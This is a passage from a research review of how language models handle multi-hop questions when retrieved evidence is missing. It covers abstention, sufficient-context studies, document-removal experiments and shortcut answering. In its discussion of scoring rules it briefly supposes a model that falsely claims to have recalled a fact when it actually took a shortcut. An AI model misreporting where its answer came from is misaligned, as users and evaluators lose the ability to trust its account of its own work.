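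Accepting another supported route is sensible, because many questions seem to have one. Meng and colleagues classify 38 percent of the HotpotQA questions and 19 percent of the MuSiQue questions they tested as having redundant evidence. The 2020 check by Trivedi and colleagues implies a lower figure for HotpotQA, about 13 percent, but it only tested whether one distractor could replace one gold paragraph. If the higher figure is right, many of the contexts labeled insufficient in the 2020 test were sufficient.

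More reasoning does not necessarily help a model notice a missing link. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared two models trained to reason at length with versions that lacked this training. Across 20 datasets, including MuSiQue's unanswerable questions, the reasoning models abstained 24 percent less on average. They often gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. These models date from early 2025, and the result covers many kinds of unanswerable question, so it does not show how often the reasoning models of late 2026 overlook a missing document.

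### Abstain, or answer from memory and say so?

All these scores depend on a decision about what the model should do when it knows the missing fact. Sato and colleagues take the strict view that a system working from documents should answer only when the documents support the answer. Deswal does too, and lists a "memory-based answer" as the failure to look for after the evidence is removed. The main argument for this view is that a reader can check a supported answer. A remembered fact may be out of date, and an observer can't tell it from a lucky shortcut.

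The other view is that the model should fill in the missing link from memory and say so. It could reply that the documents do not name the museum's founder, but that it remembers her as Hanna Reiss, whose biography gives her birthplace as Trieste. This gives the user a correct answer and a warning about which part to check, whereas refusing would withhold a useful answer. The reply also states the link that a multi-hop question is meant to test.

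The two views give opposite scores to some of the same responses:

| Response without the museum page | Answer accuracy | Abstain unless the documents suffice | Answer from memory and say so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives "Trieste" with no explanation | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Says the founder's name is missing and stops | Wrong | Right | Right only if the model does not know it |
| Says the name is missing, recalls Reiss and gives "Trieste" | Right | Wrong | Right |
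| Claims to recall Reiss, but in fact picked the only birthplace | Right | Wrong | Appears right |

Suppose a model recalls the missing fact in 60 of 100 questions, says it is relying on memory, and answers correctly. In the other 40, it does not know the fact and abstains. Its accuracy is 60 percent. It scores 40 percent if only abstaining counts as correct, and 100 percent if it may also answer from memory when it says so.

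Existing benchmarks differ on whether an answer from memory counts as a failure. In EviScope, the model must choose between answering, abstaining and reporting a conflict, so an answer from memory fails even with an explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues used a language model as the judge and told it to count sufficient caveats or expressions of uncertainty as abstention, so the reply that recalls Reiss might pass. They also excluded a dataset of web searches labeled unanswerable, because many of the questions did not need the supplied context. This suggests that they did not want to penalize a model for knowing the answer.

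The fourth row of the table shows the main weakness of the more permissive view, which relies on the model to report correctly where its answer came from. A model that took a shortcut may mistakenly report that it remembered the answer. The strict view avoids this problem but can reward a model for declining to answer too often. *StepGap* (2026), a method for checking multi-hop answers step by step, therefore separates abstentions where the evidence lacks the fact from those where the evidence contains it.

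Which response is correct should depend on the instructions. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) compares a prompt containing only the passage and question with one that also tells the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage does not give the answer. Answering from memory violates the second prompt, but calling it a failure under the first assumes a preference that the user never stated.

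A researcher can also ask for the label and the answer separately, so that the model doesn't have to choose between them. In the 2020 test, Trivedi and colleagues ignored any answer the model gave when a gold document was missing, so a model could label the context insufficient and still answer "Trieste" from memory without penalty. Another option is to ask about invented facts, which the model can't know from memory, as in the missing-evidence questions of NeoQA, a dataset about fictional news.

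## Correct answers from incomplete search results

In the tests so far, an experimenter usually chose which text to withhold. In everyday use, a document is more often missing because a search failed to find it. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this situation in *Sufficient Context*. They sorted questions by whether the supplied text was enough to answer them, and compared the models' answers in the two groups.

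### What counts as enough

Under their definition, a context *C* is sufficient for a question *Q* if and only if some answer *A*′ is plausible given the information in *C*. Plausible means that *A*′ could answer the question, so a question about a birthplace needs a location. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a rater can apply the definition without knowing the correct answer.

For multi-hop questions, the context must also contain the connections between the facts. For example, the facts that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York are enough to answer where Bob was born. The fact that his mother was born in New York is not enough on its own.

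By this standard, the biography of Reiss is insufficient without the museum page, even for a model that remembers who founded the museum. If another document named Reiss as the founder, the context would be sufficient. Judging the content this way accounts for duplicate facts, which a removal test can easily miss.

### The automatic rater

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, to label contexts in bulk. They prompted it to break the question into smaller ones, answer each from the text, and label the context as sufficient or not. Its labels matched human labels on 93 percent of 115 test items when the prompt included a worked example, and on 87 percent without one. Checking only whether the correct answer appeared in the text produced 81 percent agreement.

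None of the 115 items came from HotpotQA or MuSiQue, and the rater's labels for MuSiQue look doubtful. Joren and colleagues used the 20 paragraphs supplied with each answerable question, which should include all the gold ones, yet the rater labeled 55 percent of these contexts insufficient. The researchers had cut long contexts to 6,000 tokens (word fragments), but raising the limit to 10,000 made almost no difference. A hand check by MuSiQue's creators found some wrong labels in the dataset, but far too few to explain the 55 percent.

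Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, found a similar weakness with GPT-4o as the rater. It was right on 84 percent of HotpotQA contexts but only 59 percent of the answerable and unanswerable pairs in MuSiQue-Full, where guessing would score about 50. These figures don't measure Gemini's errors directly, but they make it likely that many of the MuSiQue contexts labeled insufficient were complete.

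### Results for the models of 2024

The main comparison covers 452 questions from FreshQA, a dataset of questions whose answers can change over time, and 500 each from MuSiQue and HotpotQA. For HotpotQA, the researchers supplied the top five results of a Wikipedia search instead of the usual ten paragraphs, so it is the clearest case of multi-hop questions for which a search missed needed documents.

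The table shows the percentage of correct answers with insufficient context, followed by the percentage with sufficient context.

| Model | FreshQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41.2 / 89.1 | 49.5 / 83.4 | 49.4 / 67.5 |
| GPT-4o | 44.1 / 89.1 | 61.4 / 83.4 | 59.5 / 71.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.3 / 73.1 | 40.4 / 74.0 | 38.3 / 66.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 6.9 / 27.5 | 10.1 / 23.3 | 37.9 / 64.1 |

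Joren and colleagues summarize the result for leading models as 35–62 percent correct with insufficient context, roughly the range of the first three rows. The rate was much lower on the 52 items that people had labeled as having insufficient context, of which the five models tested answered between 8 and 23 percent correctly. The researchers had chosen these items to be difficult, so the lower scores show that the rate depends heavily on the questions, but they don't prove that rater errors inflated the main result.

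Supplying documents also made the models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1 to 52 percent, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100 to 18.6 percent, and GPT-4o's from 34.4 to 31.2 percent. The Gemini figure without documents comes from FreshQA, and the others probably do too. Some decrease is desirable on FreshQA, because 77 percent of its contexts were sufficient. A model that abstained exactly when the context was insufficient would abstain on about 23 percent of the questions, close to Gemini's 18.6 percent. But the overall rate doesn't show whether Gemini abstained on the questions with insufficient context.

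The prompts told the models to use only the search results, so answering from memory broke the instructions. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) told another model to answer only from the context and gave it three true but irrelevant passages. The model abstained in all 147 runs, although it answered 83.7 percent of the questions correctly without documents under a different prompt. A low score after documents are removed can therefore result from following the instructions, even if the model could have answered from memory.

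### Eight explanations for a correct answer

Joren and colleagues examined correct answers that the models gave despite supposedly insufficient context, and identified eight explanations. Most correspond to one of the five routes in the museum example.

| Explanation | Example | Closest route |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no question | Whether the United States has a total eclipse this year | Lucky guess |
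| Few possible answers | Whether Chvrches or Goodbye Mr. Mackenzie has more members | Lucky guess |
| Multi-hop, with an unstated connection | The original voice of the character in the series that includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The text describes the video game and says that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but does not link the game to the series. | Recalled link |
| Multi-hop, with a missing fact | The role that an actress from *Claudine's Return* played in *Married... with Children*. The text lists the actresses but not the role. | Recalled link, with the last hop from memory |
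| Too many hops | The number of cyclists who won three major women's races in one year. The model must compare lists of races and winners. | None, if the lists are complete |
| Ambiguous question | The spouse of a cast member of *King of the Mountain*, without saying which one | Lucky guess |
| Rating error | The rater wrongly calls the context insufficient, or the grader wrongly accepts the answer. | None |
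| Correct closed-book | The model knows the answer from training. | Recalled answer |

The two multi-hop examples in the middle of the table are missing different information. In the Mickey Mouse example, the text contains the answer and the model has to supply a connection, as in the museum example without its first document. In the *Claudine's Return* example, the model has to supply the answer itself. Search results often leave out the answer in this way. The 35–62 percent range includes both kinds of example, so it doesn't estimate how often a model answers correctly when only the first document is missing.

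The list has no separate category for shortcuts, such as picking the only birthplace in the text. The question about the two bands comes closest, but it limits the choice itself. Duplicate facts should not appear in the list either, because a rater who noticed one would have labeled the context sufficient.

### How much memory explains

Joren and colleagues believe that closed-book knowledge explains most of the 35–62 percent. After excluding the questions each model answered correctly closed-book, they still found correct answers with insufficient context. GPT-4o correctly answered 48 percent of HotpotQA questions closed-book and 59.5 percent of those with insufficient context. If its closed-book rate was the same in both groups, and the documents did not make it change any correct answers, memory would explain about four fifths of the 59.5 percent, which is consistent with both statements.

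But excluding the questions a model answers correctly without documents can miss others that it could answer from memory under a different prompt. *From Crawled to Published* (2025), a paper on web search for AI systems, tested GPT-5 mini on 100 HotpotQA questions without any documents. The model answered none correctly when told to use only the supplied context, but 67 percent when told to use its own knowledge. An experimenter who relied on the first prompt would wrongly conclude that the model could answer none of the questions from memory.

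The same problem affects Gemini's results on FreshQA. Gemini abstained on every question without documents, so there were no correct closed-book answers to exclude. The correct answers it gave with documents could still have come entirely from memory.

Closed-book estimates for GPT-4o vary too. Jain and Garimella discarded every question that it answered correctly without documents, which removed 69 percent of HotpotQA and 38 percent of MuSiQue. By these figures, memory alone could account for GPT-4o's 59.5 percent on HotpotQA, but it would not explain about 23 points of the 61.4 percent that the model scored on MuSiQue with supposedly insufficient context. Complete contexts mislabeled as insufficient probably explain much of that gap.

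### Different questions in each group

The largest limitation is that the two groups contain different questions. GPT-4o scored 12 points higher on HotpotQA questions with sufficient context than on those without it, but that difference can't be attributed to a missing document alone, because the questions for which a search fails may also be harder or be about people the model knows less about.

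Suppose 50 questions are about famous people and 50 are about obscure ones. The search finds enough text to answer 40 of the questions about famous people but only 10 of those about obscure people. When the text is sufficient, the model answers 90 percent of the questions correctly for both groups. When it isn't, the model answers 60 percent correctly for famous people and 10 percent for obscure ones.

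The model then scores 90 percent on the questions with sufficient context and 20 percent on the others, a gap of 70 points. But if an experimenter removed a necessary document from each of the 50 questions with sufficient context, the model would still get half of them right, so the removal itself would lower its score by only 40 points.

Rating errors can bias the comparison in the other direction. If the rater labels many complete contexts insufficient, as it seems to have done for MuSiQue, the two groups look more alike than they should.

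The same problem affects a comparison in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), which reports that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2 percent of questions without documents and 66.1 percent with insufficient context. The first figure covers all the questions and the second only those with insufficient context, so the increase partly reflects which questions are in that group.

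In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) compare sufficient and insufficient evidence in pairs built from the same example, because differences between unrelated questions could distort the result. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026) uses a paired design for questions about Mexican regulations. Models answered 97–100 percent correctly with the evidence and 16–36 percent without it. That gap measures the effect of removing all the evidence at once. To isolate the effect of one missing link, an experimenter has to remove one document and repeat the question, as Huang and colleagues did in 2025.

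Natural search failures have the advantage of being realistic. The remaining documents are the ones a search engine ranked as relevant, and they may mislead a model in ways that simply deleting a document would not.

### Newer models

Models released since then differ widely in how they respond to incomplete evidence. Chen and colleagues told 12 open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. Depending on the model, they still answered 40 to 99 percent of the questions with insufficient evidence.

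*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) tested four newer open models on multi-hop questions that each had answered wrongly without documents. When given excerpts from relevant documents that did not contain the answer, Gemma 4 abstained 43 percent of the time, Qwen3.5 28 percent, gpt-oss 21 percent and Nemotron 3 Nano almost never. The first three abstained 11 to 15 percentage points more often when the passages came from other documents on the topic, so partial evidence seems to have made them more willing to answer. But most of the prompts also included the model's earlier wrong answer, which affected how often it abstained.

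*IRB* (2026), a benchmark that generates questions from Wikipedia and its cited sources, comes closest to repeating the original analysis. GPT-5 answered 83 percent of questions correctly when the search found every gold document and 55 percent when it missed at least one. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 74 and 38 percent. Only 6 percent of the questions are multi-hop, and a fifth contain a false assumption that the model should reject.

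Excluding questions with false assumptions, the models correctly answered 40–54 percent of the questions that they had failed closed-book and for which the search had missed a gold document. *IRB* suggests that other documents may have contained the answer, or that the retrieved text may have helped the model work it out or remember it. The closed-book prompt also allowed models to say they didn't know, so some may have known the answer but not given it.

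*Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) provides evidence for the first explanation. One of the conversational questions it used was why glucose meters don't react to other sugars. A retrieved document explained that the meter's enzyme is specific to glucose, but the dataset had marked it as irrelevant. Better search methods found more useful documents that were not marked as relevant. Among search results without a gold document, a model judging their content found the answer in 28 percent for the weakest method and 72 percent for the strongest.

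Qwen3-4B, a small model, answered 62–67 percent of the questions correctly when an unmarked document contained the answer, but only 23–30 percent when the judge found the search results insufficient. Treating every missing gold document as missing information would therefore overstate how often the model answers correctly without the evidence.

*From Crawled to Published* reports a test of GPT-5 mini on 100 multi-hop questions from HotpotQA. The model answered 34 correctly even though the search had missed part of the marked evidence. The paper attributes eight of these answers to memory, since they appeared nowhere in the retrieved text, and the other 26, which did appear there, to shortcuts.

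The second attribution is less certain. One of the 26 questions asks for a film that stars Rose McGowan and features the daughter of a character called Earl McGraw. The search found one of three marked pieces of evidence, and the retrieved text included the answer, *Planet Terror*. The model could have picked the film from its description, or it could have remembered what was missing and used the text for the rest. Since it could answer 67 percent of the full set from memory, the answer's presence in the text doesn't establish that the model took a shortcut.

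Memory is a less likely explanation for another set of questions, which ask the model to compare companies' financial figures. GPT-5 mini answered 17 of 50 (34 percent) correctly with incomplete search results, but only 6 percent from memory. In five of the 17 cases, the retrieved text did not mention the company that was the correct answer. The questions named the candidates, so the model could choose among them without knowing the figures.

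## The 2025 experiment that removed the first document

Huang and colleagues asked models the same questions twice, once with all the documents and once without the document for the first hop. They also ran a sub-question probe, asking each model the first-hop question alone, without any documents. For the Aldern Museum, the probe would be "Who founded the Aldern Museum?" The probe let the researchers separate the questions where the model already knew the missing fact from those where it didn't, which the 2020 test could not do.

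### Two models and five versions

The researchers used the 2,417 questions in MuSiQue's development set, each with up to 20 documents. In the prompt, they told the model to use only the documents and warned that some might be irrelevant, but did not mention that it could decline to answer.

The main model was Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in four versions:

- **Direct answer:** the prompt ends with the opening of an answer box, so the model has to fill in an answer immediately.
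- **Chain of thought:** the model writes out its reasoning first.
- **Fine-tuned:** the model has had further training on MuSiQue's 19,938 training questions.
- **Fine-tuned, two-way:** the model has had the same training, and can also read the documents in both directions.

Qwen normally processes text from left to right, so each word can draw only on the words before it. If Reiss's biography comes before the museum page, the model processes the biography without the information that she founded the museum. The two-way attention in the last version lets the model use all the other documents when it processes each one.

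The fifth version was Flan-T5 XL, a Google model less than half the size of Qwen2.5 7B. It is designed to process text in both directions, and the researchers did not train it on MuSiQue.

With all the documents, Qwen's four versions answered 29, 36, 58 and 63 percent of the questions correctly, in the order listed, and Flan-T5 answered 47 percent. The scoring rules differed slightly between versions. For example, answers from the fine-tuned versions had to match the reference answer exactly, while a chain-of-thought response without an answer box could count as correct if its last line contained the reference answer. The results are therefore more reliable for comparing each version before and after the removal than for comparing versions with each other.

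### Accuracy before and after the removal

Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers with all the documents, followed by the percentage without the first.

| First fact | Version | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Direct answer | 26.0 → 20.8 | 28.6 → 29.1 | 29.7 → 28.8 |
| Unknown | Chain of thought | 40.3 → 14.8 | 38.5 → 27.1 | 24.3 → 24.3 |
| Unknown | Fine-tuned | 63.9 → 36.2 | 57.7 → 54.4 | 56.2 → 57.2 |
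| Unknown | Fine-tuned, two-way | 70.9 → 37.7 | 57.0 → 55.7 | 64.9 → 61.7 |
| Unknown | Flan-T5 XL | 53.8 → 39.1 | 41.3 → 39.7 | 40.1 → 40.1 |
| Known | Direct answer | 33.6 → 33.3 | 30.8 → 29.0 | 22.8 → 22.8 |
| Known | Chain of thought | 40.2 → 30.0 | 30.8 → 39.7 | 20.7 → 23.9 |
| Known | Fine-tuned | 57.5 → 52.2 | 40.7 → 41.6 | 54.3 → 54.3 |
| Known | Fine-tuned, two-way | 62.1 → 52.2 | 39.7 → 38.3 | 75.0 → 78.3 |
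| Known | Flan-T5 XL | 51.1 → 46.8 | 36.6 → 53.7 | 39.3 → 42.9 |

Dividing each group's accuracy after the removal by its accuracy before gives an upper limit on the survival rate, the share of correct answers that stayed correct, because some answers may have gone from wrong to right. On two-hop questions, the fine-tuned model kept at most 57 percent of its correct answers when it did not know the first fact (36.2/63.9) and at most 91 percent when it did (52.2/57.5).

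Huang and colleagues do not report how many questions each group contains, but the percentages leave few possibilities. Qwen's results for four-hop questions with a known first fact, for instance, all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 92. Trivedi and colleagues give the development set's size as 1,252 two-hop, 760 three-hop and 405 four-hop questions. The following split fits every Qwen result in the table:

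| Hops | First fact unknown | First fact known |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 859 | 393 |
| 3 | 546 | 214 |
| 4 | 313 | 92 |

This split is an inference from rounded percentages. The correct answers it implies add up to each Qwen version's overall accuracy to within one question, which is a good check on the inference.

### Recall of the missing link

Two-hop questions give the clearest evidence that the models recalled the missing fact. With chain of thought, removing the first document lowered accuracy by 25.5 points when Qwen did not know the fact and by 10.2 points when it did, a difference of 15.3 points. For the fine-tuned model, the drops were 27.7 and 5.3 points, a difference of 22.4 points.

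If only shortcuts kept the answers correct, knowing the first fact should have made no difference. A model that picks the only birthplace in the documents doesn't use the founder's name, so it does equally well whether or not it remembers who she is. But a model that links the facts needs her name, and without the first document it has to remember it. The smaller drops are what we would expect if Qwen often recalled the missing fact and linked it to the remaining documents.

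The differences are also too large to attribute to chance. With the group sizes above, each has a 95 percent margin of error of about plus or minus 8 points. This margin overstates the uncertainty because it is calculated as if the results before and after the removal came from separate samples, when the questions were the same.

But a model that knows who founded a museum may also be more likely to know the founder's birthplace, and could recall the answer without either document. Qwen2.5 7B answered about 201 questions correctly closed-book, or 8.3 percent of the total. Suppose, as an extreme case, that it knew the first fact for all 201. It would know the final answer to about 29 percent of the questions in the "known" groups. If the fine-tuned model kept all of those answers and lost the others at the same rate as in the "unknown" group, its accuracy on two-hop questions would drop by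 about 12 points. The actual drop was 5.3 points, so recalled answers probably do not explain the whole difference.

Recalling the first fact accounts for a minority of the correct answers after the removal, because Qwen knew that fact for only about a third of the two-hop questions. The fine-tuned model answered about 516 two-hop questions correctly without the first document. If its accuracy had dropped as much on questions whose first fact Qwen knew as on the others, it would have answered about 88 fewer correctly, or 17 percent. The same calculation for chain of thought gives about 60 of 245 correct answers, or a quarter.

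### Correct answers when the model did not know the fact

The fine-tuned model answered 36.2 percent of two-hop questions correctly even though the first document had been removed and the model had failed the probe. In the museum example, it should have had no way to tell which biography to read.

Qwen could have remembered some of the final answers directly. But even if all 201 of its correct closed-book answers were to two-hop questions with an unknown first fact, they would cover only 23 percent of those questions. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, tested Qwen2.5 7B and several other small models on two-hop MuSiQue questions without documents and found accuracy close to zero. They counted only exact matches, which partly explains why their figure is lower. The gap between closed-book accuracy and accuracy after the removal is wider for Flan-T5, which answered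 3.1 percent of all questions correctly closed-book but 39.1 percent of the two-hop questions with an unknown first fact after the removal.

The probe may also have missed facts the model knew. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, argue that strict grading rejects many correct answers because the model words them differently from the reference. Llama-3.1-70B scored 32.3 F1 on their general-knowledge questions when it answered freely, and 46.0 when they restricted it to one standard form of each answer. Huang and colleagues do not give the wording of their probe or the rule for grading it, and they seem to have used one response per question.

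Errors of this kind would have to be very common to explain the 36.2 percent. If the fine-tuned model got every question wrong when it truly did not know the first fact, and its accuracy on the misjudged questions fell from 63.9 to 58.6 percent as in the "known" group, then about 62 percent of the facts labeled unknown would have to be known (36.2/58.6). Qwen would then know roughly three quarters of all the first facts in the two-hop questions. This is hard to believe, because the dataset was built to exclude facts that earlier models could recall, and Qwen answers only 8.3 percent of the full questions from memory.

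Another document may sometimes have contained the missing fact. The researchers removed one document per question and do not report checking the others for duplicates. Meng and colleagues classified 19 percent of the MuSiQue questions they tested as having redundant evidence. If the same share applied here, and the fine-tuned model answered those questions as well as before the removal, they would contribute about 12 of the 36.2 points. Allowing another 8 points for recalled answers leaves about 16 points that neither explanation covers.

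Shortcuts are the most likely explanation for those remaining points. A program that read only one paragraph scored 32 F1 on MuSiQue after training on it, so the dataset contains patterns that let a model find answers without linking documents. Fine-tuning could have taught Qwen the same patterns, but not the missing facts, because the training and development sets don't share those facts.

The evidence for shortcuts is much weaker for chain of thought. Its score of 14.8 percent is about 127 questions, fewer than the 201 that Qwen answered closed-book, so recalled answers could account for all of them. Duplicate facts and errors in the probe could also account for much of a score this low.

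Chain of thought also did worse than direct answering on these questions after the removal (14.8 against 20.8 percent), although it had done much better with all the documents. A model that writes out its reasoning is more likely to look for the founder's name and get stuck when it can't find it. Getting stuck would be a good sign about how the model reasons, but it lowers accuracy. Some of the wrong answers may also have been statements that the documents were incomplete, but the table does not list these separately.

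### Longer questions hardly changed

Removing the first document hurt performance less on questions with more hops. When the first fact was unknown, the fine-tuned model's score fell by 27.7 points on two-hop questions and 3.3 points on three-hop questions, and rose by one point on four-hop questions.

One reason is that a longer question may not have a single first document. MuSiQue has five patterns for questions with three or four hops, and in three of them the reasoning starts in two places. For example, one four-hop question asks when the people who captured Malakoff came to the region where Philipsburg is located. One part of the chain leads from Philipsburg to Saint Martin and then to the Caribbean, and the other leads from Malakoff to the French. Removing the document about Philipsburg leaves the second part intact, and a model that can still identify the French may not need the name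 of the region to find when they arrived.

A model can also skip the beginning of a single chain, as in the earlier example about the population of Trieste. Another MuSiQue question asks when Napoleon occupied the city where Marie Antoinette's mother died, but identifies Marie Antoinette only by the style she introduced at court. If only one document mentions Napoleon occupying a city, a model can take the date, 1805, from it without identifying either woman.

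The accuracy with all the documents also suggests that the models did not work through every hop. The two-way version answered at most 70.9 percent of two-hop questions correctly. If it had to get every hop right, and was equally likely to succeed at each, it should have answered about half of the four-hop questions correctly (0.709² ≈ 0.50). It answered at least 64.9 percent. The two sets of questions may differ in other ways, but Trivedi and colleagues found a similar contrast in 2021. Their best program, which answered one hop at a time, scored 57.9 F1 on two-hop questions, 47.9 on three-hop and 28.1 on four-hop. A program that went straight to the answer scored around 42 whatever the number of hops.

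The small drops on longer questions therefore mean that removing only the first document was a weak test for those questions. To find out how much of a four-hop chain a model uses, an experimenter would also have to remove the later documents.

### Attention to the last document

Huang and colleagues also examined where the model looked for its answer. As it produces each token, a language model gives the earlier tokens attention weights, which add up to 1. It does this many times in parallel, in units called attention heads, and repeats the process over a series of layers. The researchers measured the attention that a document *d* receives at layer *l* with an "information contribution" score:

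IC*ₗ*(*d*) = (1 / |*A*||*H*|) × Σ (attention from *a* to all of *d* in head *h*), summed over every *a* in *A* and *h* in *H*

Here *A* is the set of tokens in the answer and *H* is the set of attention heads. A score of 0.2 means that, on average, a fifth of the attention goes to that document while the model writes its answer.

When Qwen answered correctly, it gave the most attention to the last document, which contains the answer. Its attention was more evenly spread when it answered incorrectly. The researchers then shuffled the documents 20 times for each question and kept the answer from the order that produced the highest attention on any one document. This raised the accuracy of direct answering from 28.6 to 33.7 percent, so the score gives some indication of whether an answer is right.

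Removing the first document barely changed the attention to the last one. For three- and four-hop questions, the remaining documents' attention scores stayed nearly the same at every layer. The scores changed most for two-hop questions, but still only slightly. The comparison covers direct answering and both fine-tuned versions, but not chain of thought, whose accuracy dropped sharply.

Qwen's attention scores stayed stable without the museum page, which suggests that it usually found the right biography anyway, perhaps by matching words in the question. Otherwise, we would expect its attention to spread over several biographies. The small changes in accuracy on longer questions fit this explanation. But a model that had memorized facts about Reiss would also attend to her biography, so the scores can't show whether QwenMatched words or recalled the facts. The scores are also averages over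 many questions, which could hide a change in the ones where the model needed the first document.

Average attention can also be a poor measure of what a model uses. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) tested how well attention predicts the effect of removing parts of a text. For one of the models, Phi-3.5-mini, attention averaged over all heads and layers predicted this effect quite poorly. Some heads focused on the relevant figures in a passage, while others focused on seemingly unrelated words. Predictions improved when the researchers fitted a weight for each head. Huang and colleagues keep the layers separate but average over heads, so their score may have a similar weakness. The change in accuracy after removing a document is more direct evidence that the document mattered.

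### Guessing, or falling back on memory?

Huang and colleagues suspected that models might only be guessing. They concluded that models fail to detect when they lack information and "default to parametric knowledge" even when told to use only the documents.

On two-hop questions, the smaller drops on known facts support the claim about memory. "Guessing" describes the other correct answers less accurately. A model choosing blindly from 19 documents would rarely be right, so one that is right 36 percent of the time must be using some clue in the question or the documents.

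The experiment doesn't support the claim that models don't recognize what they don't know. The direct-answer prompt forced the model to answer, and the fine-tuned versions had trained only on answerable questions. Even with chain of thought, a response that correctly pointed out that the founder was missing would count as wrong, just like one that gave the wrong person's birthplace. To test the claim, the researchers would have needed to count such responses separately, as Trivedi and colleagues did when they asked models to label each context as sufficient or insufficient.

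The researchers also say that after the removal, accuracy on longer questions generally increased when the model knew the first fact, and they take this as a sign that it was relying on memory. But the model had the same memory before the removal. If it already knew who founded the museum, losing the museum page might do no harm, but memory alone doesn't explain why it would do better. Something about the removed document would have to have been lowering its accuracy.

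Most of the increases are too small to need an explanation. Six of the ten results for longer questions with a known first fact went up, but based on the inferred group sizes, four of those increases each amount to three questions or fewer. The increase from 75.0 to 78.3 percent, for example, is a change from 69 to 72 correct answers out of 92. Huang and colleagues also single out the fine-tuned model's increase from 56.2 to 57.2 percent on four-hop questions with an unknown first fact, which is three more correct answers out of 313. Changing only the order of the gold documents moved this model's overall accuracy by 1 to 2.5 points.

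The other two increases are larger. With chain of thought, Qwen went from about 66 to 85 correct answers out of 214 three-hop questions. Flan-T5 went from 36.6 to 53.7 percent on three-hop questions. Judging again from the percentages, that is probably an increase from 30 to 44 correct answers out of 82. How surprising Flan-T5's increase is depends on how many answers changed in each direction. If 24 became right and 10 became wrong, chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 40 comparisons, and the table contains 30 comparisons.

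A shorter context may have helped a little. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answered 40 percent of two-hop MuSiQue questions correctly when it received only the two gold documents, but 23 percent on average when they added 16 distractors. Removing one document out of 20 should have a much smaller effect. Huang and colleagues did not run a control that removed an unneeded document instead, which would have measured this effect.

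### Different questions in the two groups

Each question is compared with itself before and after the removal, but the known and unknown groups contain different questions. On three-hop questions with all the documents, the fine-tuned model scored 57.7 percent when it did not know the first fact and 40.7 percent when it did. Knowing a fact should not make a question harder, so the groups must differ in some other way. If questions with well-known first facts also offer more shortcuts, those shortcuts would account for some of the 22.4-point difference that looks like recall.

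The same group sizes fit the results for all four versions of Qwen, which suggests that the researchers probed the model once and used the same groups throughout, though fine-tuning may have changed which facts it could recall. Flan-T5 had its own probe results and showed the same pattern on two-hop questions, with a drop of 14.7 points when it didn't know the first fact and 4.3 when it did. This provides only limited reassurance, because the percentages suggest that Flan-T5 knew the first fact for fewer than 100 of these questions, so the smaller drop may reflect only two to four answers.

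The removal results also come from a single dataset. Huang and colleagues repeated their tests of document order and distance on 6,783 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, but did not repeat the removal test. Both models could answer few MuSiQue questions from memory, whereas GPT-4o answered 27 percent exactly right without any documents in Fang and colleagues' tests. A larger model could recall more of the missing facts, so recall would probably account for more of its correct answers than the 17 to 25 percent estimated here for Qwen.

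## Whether the model recalls the missing link or skips it

Huang and colleagues' probe tested which facts Qwen could recall when asked directly, so it doesn't show which facts Qwen recalled while answering the full question. Qwen may be able to recall that Hanna Reiss founded the Aldern Museum and still answer the full question without using that fact. It may also fail the probe but recall the fact once her biography is in the prompt.

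If the model answers by recalling that Reiss founded the museum, then making it treat someone else as the founder should change its answer to that person's birthplace, whereas a model using a shortcut would give the same answer as before. Few experiments make this change directly. More often, researchers ask about each hop separately, look for the bridge entity inside the network, or ask the model where its answer came from.

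### Asking about each hop separately

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering*, tested two models from 2020. UnifiedQA answered from memory, while RAG also received passages. The researchers split each two-hop question into two simpler ones. For example, "On which continent is Limonese Creole spoken?" becomes one question about the country where people speak it (Costa Rica) and another about the continent Costa Rica is on.

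| Sub-questions answered correctly | Full question correct, UnifiedQA | Full question correct, RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 85% | 88% |
| Only the second | 46% | 75% |

If the models had needed the first hop, the percentages in the bottom row should have been close to zero. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models were taking shortcuts. In one example, a model wrongly named the Indianapolis Colts as the winners of a 2006 football championship, but still gave the right stadium for "the team that claimed the 2006 NFC championship", the Seattle Seahawks.

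However, many of the first-hop failures were less serious than this. Another question asks which Super Bowl-winning team Reggie Bush played for in 2011. The dataset lists two teams for him that year, and a model had to name both, and no others, to pass the first sub-question. A model that named only the New Orleans Saints would fail it despite having the team needed for the full question. Judging from RAG's scores on each type of question, about 60 percent of its first-hop failures were on question types where the first sub-question usually has several answers. The 75 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how often RAG skipped a bridge entity.

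The experiment also shows that a model's answer to a separate sub-question can be an unreliable guide to the intermediate answer it reaches during the full question. When the researchers asked the models to give the intermediate answer while working on the full question, RAG gave the same answer as it had to the separate sub-question 80 percent of the time, and UnifiedQA only 51 percent. A model that fails the sub-question might therefore have produced the right name during the full question, and a model that passes it might not have.

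### Documents in different languages

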